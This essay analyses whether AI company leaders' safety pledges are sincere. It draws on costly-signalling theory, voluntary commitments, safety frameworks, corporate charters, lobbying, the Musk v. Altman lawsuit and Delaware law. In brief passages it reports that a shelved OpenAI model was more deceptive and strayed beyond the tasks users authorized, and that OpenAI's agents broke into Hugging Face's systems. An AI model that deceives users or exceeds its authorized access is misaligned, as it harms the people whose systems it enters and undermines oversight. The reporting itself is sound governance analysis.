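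Suppose a company gains goodwill worth 10 units from legislators and recruits if people believe it takes catastrophe seriously. It can pledge to release no model until outside testers have cleared it. A sincere company would have held back most of its dangerous models anyway, so it loses only 6 by pledging. An insincere company would lose 15, because it would have to give up releases it badly wants. Pledging leaves the sincere company 4 better off and would leave the insincere one 5 worse off. Only the sincere company pledges, so listeners can believe a company that does.

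A pledge sorts companies in this way when the gain lies between the two costs:

cost if sincere < gain from being believed < cost if insincere

Suppose instead that a company can drop the pledge whenever it likes. The insincere company plans to keep the pledge until a model fails a test, then announce that circumstances have changed. It loses 2 in bad press and keeps the 10. Both companies therefore pledge, and a listener who thought beforehand that 30% of companies were sincere should still think so afterward. Outsiders can fix this by increasing the penalty for breaking a pledge. If journalists and researchers kept track, and a company lost 12 instead of 2 for breaking its pledge, the insincere company would stop making one.

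A pledge can also cost too much to be informative. If rivals would take so many customers that even a sincere company would lose 12 by pledging, no company would pledge, and listeners could learn nothing from the lack of pledges. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) raises this possibility, noting that well-intentioned developers may be unable to afford better practices on their own.

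### Four kinds of cost

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied this theory to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*, which describes four kinds of costly signal. Two come from the political scientist James Fearon's work on how states show resolve. Quek (2020) derived the other two in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* by asking when the signaler incurs the cost and whether later conduct changes it.

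| Kind | When the company pays | CSET's example | A case at an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test models | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if safety measures fell behind |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities | OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve a finished model |
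| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems | Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude model |
| Reducible costs | Now, but later conduct can earn some of it back | More interpretable models | Spending on interpretability that pays off only if the company uses it to find faults |

Quek also ran experiments on how people judge such signals. Sunk, installment and tied-hands costs made a signal more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when they were low. The experiments concerned conflicts between states, so they are only suggestive about companies, but they give some reason to doubt that many small gestures are as credible as one large one.

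The CSET report's own example is Anthropic's decision to delay releasing Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The report credited Anthropic with avoiding the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was then on OpenAI's board, and Altman's complaint about the passage contributed to the dispute that led to his brief removal in November 2023. It is unclear how much the delay slowed the race, since OpenAI's staff may have heard what Claude could do anyway. But Anthropic still gave up early sales and publicity, and that sacrifice is the evidence of its sincerity.

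Anthropic has since made larger sacrifices. According to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, on April 7, 2026, it published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and declined to release the model publicly because it was too good at hacking. About 50 vetted cybersecurity partners got access, The Next Web reported. But an insincere company might have done the same, because announcing a product too powerful to release is good advertising and a wave of hacking traced to Claude would have been ruinous.

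Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons is harder to explain as marketing. It lost the company a contract and made it the first American firm the Pentagon labeled a supply-chain risk. But a sacrifice is evidence only of the belief behind it, and this one reveals little about Amodei's views on extinction. Nor does it show a general reluctance to do military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recounts that when reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he did not know how the military had used it. He maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

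Superintelligence makes this method less reliable. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They identify two obstacles that also apply to companies. One is that the prize may be far larger than any cost. In the example above, being believed was worth 10 to either company. If an insincere company expects to control superintelligence unless someone stops it first, being believed might be worth 100 to it, and a cost of 15 would no longer deter it. Patell and Guest conclude that sunk and installment costs can't work in such a case, because the aggressive party gains more from looking harmless than the restrained party does.

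The other obstacle is that people change and organizations replace them. A promise that was sincere in 2023 may bind nobody by 2026 if the people who made it have left or come to enjoy their power. Patell and Guest think reducible costs are among the more promising remedies. For example, a government could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. An AI company could do the same with shares or cash, but the sum would have to be enormous to matter to someone who expected to control the future.

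### Promises to governments

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting on risks. Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and item, agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

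A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, so a company could keep every promise and still score badly because it didn't publish evidence of doing so. A high score can also overstate what a company has done. Most of the 16 companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them make no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

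The individual items are more revealing than the totals. Every company reported what its models could do, which it would have done anyway to attract customers. The average for protecting model weights, which is expensive, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to be discreet about security, but much less reason to be secretive about whether they have empowered their trust and safety teams, and only Google and Inflection showed that they had. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the commitments had changed anyone's behavior, and an insincere company can promise to do what is already profitable as easily as a sincere one can.

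The companies promised more at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen of them, and later four others, agreed to publish safety frameworks setting out what level of risk they would consider intolerable and how they would stay below it. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, each company also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. The companies were to publish these thresholds by early 2025.

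Twelve companies had published a safety framework by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese developer Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's immaturity can't fully explain the low scores. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and didn't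 make clear who could order a pause. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' promises but didn't investigate whether the companies had kept them. Such an investigation would be difficult because the promises are so vague. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that a reviewer who grades commitments as written will often have to guess at their meaning, and suggests that the company and the reviewer first turn them into specific controls, as financial auditors do. In terms of the earlier example, vague wording keeps the cost of breaking a pledge at 2.

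### OpenAI's computing power and Anthropic's pause

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more intelligent than people, and warned that such AI could lead to human extinction. It made a promise specific enough to check: the team would get 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far, spread over four years. Computing power is an AI company's scarcest resource, so the promise looked like evidence that OpenAI took the risk seriously.

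*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%, according to Quartz's summary. In 2026 the *New Yorker* put the figure at 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when it could still have argued that it had three years left to deliver. Both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already resigned. Leike wrote that he had been "disagreeing with OpenAI leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time", as Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported.

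The evidence against OpenAI is good, though the sources for the figures are anonymous. Two investigations two years apart reached the same conclusion, and Leike's public complaint is consistent with it. OpenAI benefited from the announcement in 2023 and faced the consequences, mostly embarrassment, in 2024. An insincere company would plan to act this way, but a sincere one might do the same if ChatGPT's success left it desperately short of chips.

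Anthropic's case is different because it changed its promise publicly. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first of the safety frameworks, and committed Anthropic to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in 2026, weakened that commitment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asked Anthropic to reverse the "walk-back". It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four now made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

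The institute's index graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a panel of seven outside experts. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got above a D+ for existential safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long advocated aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its fears. This is a reason to discount the grades, but less of a reason to doubt the finding about pauses, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

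Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees the revision as proof of her long-held suspicion. The institute quotes her as arguing that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. But a company that only wanted the veneer could have kept the old wording and quietly ignored it, as OpenAI apparently did with its 20% pledge. Anthropic instead made the change openly and accepted the criticism. The revision does prove that the pledge was revocable, which made it weaker evidence of sincerity in 2023 than many people assumed.

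Some promises are never written down. Critics accuse Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, then releasing models that it advertised as the best in the world. Outsiders can't judge whether leaders kept to an impression they gave in a private conversation, so a promise of this kind doesn't bind anyone.

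OpenAI appears to have kept its word in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI lost whatever it had spent on the model and some weeks of sales, since the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

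An insincere company would have had reasons to shelve it too. Businesses don't want to buy an AI agent that lies to them, and OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems, so another incident might have brought lawsuits and regulation. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI's internal standards can stop a release than that its leaders fear extinction.

### What companies ask for and what they lobby against

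AI leaders often say they can't slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. That reason doesn't apply to a law that binds every company, so a company's response to such a law is unusually good evidence of whether its leaders meant what they said.

At the Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models and asked Congress to require independent audits. The following year, OpenAI opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

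Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law, accused technology companies of hypocrisy in September 2026. He wrote that they have a long history of "messaging one thing and then paying their lobbyists" and trade associations to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he cited OpenAI as his example, accusing it of trying to weaken or block bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits. If he is right, OpenAI was opposing state requirements very similar to what its chief executive had asked Congress for three years earlier.

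OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, told Axios, "My preferred policy is to have one. Right now we don't have one." Ball's answer was candid, but it addressed incident reports rather than the audits Bores had asked about.

OpenAI does support some outside checks. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that the company was backing a measure called FRONTIER, and that leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Hassabis had proposed such a body in July, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. So the talks began before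 Coxon's resignation and were not a hurried response to it. But companies that help design the body that tests them can influence how strict its tests are, while a state legislature might require a test they can't pass.

Opposing one bill is weak evidence that a company doesn't want regulation, since it may think the bill is badly drafted or prefer one national rule to fifty different ones. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless found a pattern at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, whose leaders' reassuring messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their policy positions into line with their stated commitments. Companies can also influence lawmakers without taking a position on any bill. In early 2026, for example, Google and Meta launched a political spending group focused on California, as Transformer's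 *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* noted.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere but held back by rivals, or insincere. Suppose also that a sincere company would oppose 40% of the bills that bind all companies, because many bills have flaws, and an insincere one would oppose 80%. After the company opposes one bill, the chance that it is insincere rises from 50% to 67%. After three, it is 89%, provided the company had a separate reason each time. If it opposed all three because it wanted a federal law, they are little more evidence than one, and its response when Congress takes up a bill is a better test.

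### Emails, notes and testimony

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over what their leaders wrote when they did not expect the public to read it. Musk's suit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins has made public years of emails and private notes, which readers can compare with what the same people were telling the public at the time.

Altman's private and public statements about the danger of AI agreed. In February 2015 he published on his blog the warning about superhuman machine intelligence that Senator Blumenthal later quoted back to him. That May he emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no product to promote. But he wanted money from Musk, who was rich and known to fear AI, so even the private email may have been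 written to suit its reader.

OpenAI's public and private statements about openness differed. When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI announced that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work". Three weeks later, Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open", and that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The announcement did not promise permanent openness, so it was not strictly false, but the founders left out something they knew that would have mattered to the scientists they were recruiting. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to the plan he was suing over.

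Private notes have the smallest audience. In November 2017, while the founders were negotiating with Musk over OpenAI's future, Brockman wrote in his notes that if they professed commitment to the nonprofit and converted it to a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". Musk's lawyers treated this as evidence of deceit, and OpenAI complained that the lawyers had taken the notes out of context. Brockman's sentence can support either side, because it shows both that he was seriously considering a conversion and that he was reluctant to make a promise he might break.

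Testimony under oath adds a penalty for lying, but it works best on facts that somebody can check. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, it told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid". In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". The board had evidently received a harsher account than it published. Sutskever also testified that he had relied heavily on secondhand accounts, so his testimony is strong evidence of what he believed but much weaker evidence that Altman lied. According to Tech Brew, the independent investigation that followed Altman's removal did not produce a written report.

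None of these documents contains a private estimate of the chance of extinction, so they are more useful for judging how frank the founders were about their plans than how frightened they were. Most date from before 2018, long before OpenAI had customers to reassure or shares to sell, so they can't confirm or refute Coxon's claim about what executives say in private today. Lawyers and campaigners also choose which passages to publicize. Fortune (2025) described "The OpenAI Files", in which two watchdog groups gathered legal documents, press reports and insiders' accounts that cast doubt on the company's leadership. Damaging statements are easy to find in such a collection, but it is hard to tell from it how typical they were.

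### Promises to stop if others stop

Critics have asked for conditional pledges since Barnett drafted a sample statement in 2023. In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, asking Hassabis to state publicly that the company would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, within days of each other, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had also expressed support for a pause. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI also released new flagship models and filed to go public in the same fortnight.

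As the Future of Life Institute describes the conditions, a pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. The US government opposed the idea. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that September, arguing that China wouldn't.

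Such a pledge costs an insincere company almost nothing as long as the condition is unlikely to be met. Suppose stopping would cost the company 100 and being believed is again worth 10. If there is a 2% chance that everyone else agrees, the expected cost of the pledge is 2, so the company makes it. If the chance rises to 20%, the expected cost is 20, so the company has to back out or add new conditions. A sincere leader, who wants everyone to stop, has no reason to do either. The pledge therefore becomes better evidence of sincerity as agreement becomes more likely, and a leader who starts adding conditions when China begins negotiating reveals more than one who pledged when agreement was unlikely.

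Leaders could make stronger pledges without waiting for China. A leader who promised to stop if the two nearest American competitors did would run a much higher risk of having to stop. Naming an outside judge and a trigger, such as a particular result in a dangerous-capability test, would make a pledge harder to evade. The companies once promised to pause by themselves if their models became too dangerous, but several have replaced that with a promise to pause if everybody does. Altman and Brockman declared in November that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, but they did not name a trigger.

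Conditional pledges are still useful, because a sincere leader whose company would lose too much by stopping alone has few other ways to invite rivals to stop together. If three companies each announce that they would stop if the other two did, they learn that they could reach an agreement, which none of them could have known if all had stayed silent. Employees and legislators can also quote the pledge if a company is offered such a deal and declines it.

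Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, then wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The pause was partial and followed an embarrassing accident, but it shows that the claim that "we can't slow down alone" is not always true.

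### Reading a mismatch

When a leader's conduct doesn't match an earlier statement, at least one of three things is true: the leader changed their mind, something prevented them from acting on their view, or they didn't mean what they said. The mismatch alone doesn't show which, but other evidence often can.

| Evidence | Changed view | Constraint | Insincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public explanation | Announces the new view and gives reasons | Names the obstacle, such as rivals or investors | Keeps repeating the old statement |
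| Private records from the time of the statement | Agree with the statement | Agree with the statement | Contradict it |
| Laws that would bind all rivals | Opposes them if no longer worried | Mostly supports them | Mostly opposes them |
| Behavior once the obstacle is gone | Does not change | Returns to the promise | Finds another obstacle |

More than one explanation can apply, since commercial pressure can also change what a leader sincerely believes. Dates help distinguish them, because a view that changes after new technical evidence is more trustworthy than one that changes in the month when keeping a promise would have become expensive.

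Anthropic's weakening of its pause commitment looks most like a result of constraint. The company announced the change, has kept warning about the danger, and supported at least one law that would have bound its rivals. This explanation would be much harder to defend if the other leading companies verifiably agreed to pause and Anthropic carried on.

OpenAI's 20% pledge is more suspicious, because the company neither announced a change nor named an obstacle before the press found out. A shortage of chips could explain a delay or a smaller share, but it doesn't easily explain 1% to 2% on the oldest machines, or why the leaders who had announced the 20% did not tell the public about the shortfall. OpenAI's internal emails about the team's requests for chips could settle the question, if a court ever makes them public.

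## What charters that promise to benefit humanity commit a company to

OpenAI announced its 20% computing pledge in a blog post and let it lapse without saying so. OpenAI and Anthropic have also written a promise to benefit humanity into documents that are harder to abandon. Some of these are only web pages, but others are certificates of incorporation, which a company files with a state in order to exist and which a court can apply.

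### OpenAI's Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first, as a trustee must. OpenAI also promises not to enable uses of AI that "harm humanity" or give too much power to too few people.

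OpenAI's charter promises to avoid enabling "uses" of AI that harm humanity, which would plainly include killing everyone. But the word "uses" fits a terrorist using a chatbot better than an AI system that escapes and acts by itself. OpenAI addresses the danger of such a system under a separate heading, where it commits to the research needed to make AGI safe. That section doesn't define "safe" or name a level of risk at which OpenAI would stop.

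The Charter's most specific promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. This is far more than most companies have promised about a competitor, but OpenAI decides whether the rival's values are good enough and how close it is to AGI. The pledge also applies only if OpenAI is behind. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the AI race, largely because of its business customers. OpenAI could answer that leading in sales isn't the same as being close to AGI, and no outsider could prove OpenAI wrong.

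In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed the pledge among the features of its structure that it said would give it good incentives. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, a new statement of what guides the company. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That may go too far, because the Charter, including the pledge, was still on OpenAI's website in June. But when OpenAI (2026) restated its mission that month, it named five newer principles as its guide, among them democratization, resilience and "universal prosperity". It is therefore unclear, even to an employee, which text would govern a race with Anthropic.

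### The changing mission

American nonprofits describe their mission to the tax authorities every year, so there is a public record of how OpenAI's wording has changed. In an early filing with California, OpenAI (2017) described its goal as advancing digital intelligence in the way most likely to "benefit humanity as a whole", unconstrained by a need to make money. Gioino (2026) traced the later changes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compares the yearly versions and shows that the 2024 filing dropped the references to safety and to financial return, leaving only the sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity.

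The certificate of incorporation, not the tax form, sets a nonprofit's legal purpose, so OpenAI probably changed none of its obligations when it removed the word "safely" from the mission on its tax form. Critics objected to the edit, which does show what OpenAI chose to emphasize. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) still described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI.

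A smaller change, from "humanity as a whole" to "all of humanity", may matter more. If a technology made 7.9 billion people better off and ruined 100 million, it would benefit humanity as a whole, since the gains outweigh the losses, but it wouldn't literally benefit *all* of humanity. The newer wording is stricter, but a court is unlikely to read it literally because almost no technology in history would meet that standard.

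### Anthropic, and the companies without a promise

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its 2021 certificate of incorporation committed it to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to a copy that Willison quoted. Later versions replaced that ending, and in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the purpose is "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

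Anthropic's stated purpose is therefore to *develop* AI. Directors who decided it was responsible to stop for good would have to argue that stopping is a way of developing AI responsibly. A temporary pause fits the wording much better. OpenAI's mission is easier to reconcile with stopping, since a company could try to ensure that AGI benefits everyone by making sure nobody builds it too early.

The other large developers have made no comparable legal promise. Neither Meta nor Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is a public benefit corporation. Musk set up xAI as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023, gave up that status the next year and later merged the company into SpaceX, which is not a public benefit corporation either. Ortutay (2026) writes in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the few public benefit corporations already trading publicly in November 2026 were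 all far smaller, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker. Google printed its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its 2004 prospectus, but the words had no legal force.

### Would replacing humanity break the promise?

None of these texts mentions human survival or defines "humanity", so a reader has to infer from the rest of the wording whether they rule out successionism.

| Text | Nearest thing to a promise of survival | Could it allow AI to replace people? |
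|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | No enabling of uses that "harm humanity" | If nobody is harmed along the way, or if the successors count as humanity |
| Mission of OpenAI's nonprofit and company | AGI "benefits all of humanity" | The same |
| Anthropic's purpose in 2021 | "Improvement of humanity" | Most easily, if people become software |
| Anthropic's purpose now | "Long-term benefit of humanity" | Only if the successors count as humanity |
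| Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | No public benefit purpose | Nothing to breach |

A sudden extinction would violate every promise in the table, because it would kill the people who were supposed to benefit. It is harder to say whether slow replacement would violate them. Suppose everyone alive has a long and happy life with AI companions, hardly anyone has children, and the last human dies contentedly in 2250. A successionist could claim that AGI benefited all of humanity, because each person gained from it. That claim is harder to defend under Anthropic's "long-term" wording, because no humans would be left to benefit in 2300.

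People who want humans to become posthuman can more easily reconcile their goal with these charters. If uploaded minds are human, a world containing only uploads satisfies all four texts, and Anthropic's 2021 phrase "technological improvement of humanity" almost describes such a world. Anthropic presumably had medicine and education in mind, and its newer wording removes the unintended resemblance.

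The promises are even weaker on keeping humans in control, since a wise AI that ruled forever and treated everyone well would benefit humanity. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 statement on human control therefore goes well beyond the mission of OpenAI, the company they run.

The charters also describe a result without limiting the risk a company may take to achieve it. A leader who would build AI that had a 90% chance of curing every disease and a 10% chance of killing everyone can sincerely say that he is working to benefit humanity, and so can a leader who would refuse to build it at those odds.

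### What Delaware asks of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the board of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of everyone the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. If a company's product could kill everyone, its conduct materially affects everyone, so the board has to weigh people's interest in staying alive even if the named public benefit doesn't mention it.

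But the legislature didn't say how much weight each of the three interests should get, and it gave directors broad protection. A director's decision about the balance satisfies their duties if it is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock is not by itself a conflict.

Suppose a new model would bring in $20 billion, and the safety staff see a 2% chance that it causes a disaster. The board reads their report, debates it for a day and votes to release the model. To win in court, a challenger would have to show that no sensible person could have made that decision, which would be nearly impossible when rivals are releasing similar models every month. If the board voted to shelve the model instead, an investor challenging that decision would face the same obstacle. The law thus protects cautious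 and reckless boards about equally, provided they inform themselves before deciding.

This protection still matters to a cautious board because directors of ordinary companies have less of it. In July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors of ordinary companies must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", while directors of public benefit corporations must balance stockholders' interests with others. *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's share offering, treats this contrast as central to the company's case. Gadinis also gave Ortutay the example of Twitter. In 2022 Musk offered far more for the company than its advisers thought it was worth, and its directors had to sell even if they believed he would run it badly. A public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the public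 before selling.

Anthropic similarly writes that the arrangement gives the board "legal latitude". Directors can sacrifice profit for safety without fearing their shareholders, but the law puts little pressure on them to do so.

Directors must also report on their progress, but only every two years and only to stockholders. They choose the goals and the measurements themselves. The statute allows a company to promise public reports or an outside certifier but requires neither.

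### Who may sue

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it owes a fiduciary duty to humanity. Under Delaware law, however, the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, is risking human lives therefore can't sue it for violating its purpose clause.

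Shareholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if its stock trades on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth. Anthropic closed its first day of trading on November 19, 2026, worth about $1.75 trillion. Two percent of that is $35 billion, more than almost any campaigner could raise. Because Anthropic is now listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough, which is about a ten-thousandth of 1% of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could bring a case together, and so could a charity with a modest endowment.

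Anthropic created this opening for lawsuits by going public, but it may not help humanity much. The same rule lets a hedge fund sue because it thinks Anthropic spends too much on safety, and far more investors are of that kind. Courts would apply the lenient standard for directors' decisions to any suit. Damages are also unlikely, since a director's failure to balance the required interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

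A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the state attorney general acts for the people it exists to help. The Delaware Department of Justice has said that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity" and that the attorney general represents them. Delaware, a state of about a million people, elects its attorney general. California's attorney general has a similar role because OpenAI's nonprofit holds charitable assets there.

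### Musk's lawsuit

*Musk v. Altman* might have settled whether a donor can enforce the promise too. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years. In 2024 he sued for breach of charitable trust, which means using money accepted for a charitable purpose for something else. He also claimed unjust enrichment, accusing Altman and Brockman of getting rich from what he had funded as a charity.

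The trial, which also made the founders' private notes and emails public, lasted three weeks in Oakland in the spring of 2026. The jury deliberated for less than two hours. According to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), the nine jurors found that Musk had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his suit outside the three-year limit. The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day, May 18, and dismissed the case. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* reported that she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

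OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit against it, but no court has found that it kept its promise. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) noted that the jury stopped at the first question on the verdict form. It never decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI violated one, or whether Microsoft helped. It also didn't consider OpenAI's defense that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

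The ground for the decision makes a mission hard to enforce when a company changes gradually. OpenAI moved away from its original form over years, as it added a for-profit arm, took outside investment and repeatedly rewrote its mission statement. A donor who sued at the first step would look paranoid and have little harm to point to, but by the time the change was unmistakable, it might be too late to sue.

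### The conditions of 2025

The attorneys general achieved much more than Musk, and without a trial. OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware opened a review in October 2024, and both Delaware and California pressed the company to change the plan. Critics petitioned California to intervene. OpenAI (2025) replied that it would remain "fully compliant with its legal obligations" and that many of the critics' legal arguments would fail under a fair account of the facts. But by then it had agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, and in October 2025 the two states let a revised plan proceed with conditions.

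The business became a public benefit corporation with the same mission as the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's announcement contain the main terms:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and may not consider the financial interests of stockholders.
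- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director had to be independent of it as well.
- The company reports publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.
- California gets 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control.

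Disputes with California go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Charter also gained some standing, because OpenAI told California it would publish the document and told Delaware it would use the document's principles to carry out the mission. A 2025 letter from Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, had listed the stop-and-assist pledge among the safeguards whose fate was unknown. An attorney general could now object if OpenAI deleted the Charter. Forcing OpenAI to help a rival would be much harder, because OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

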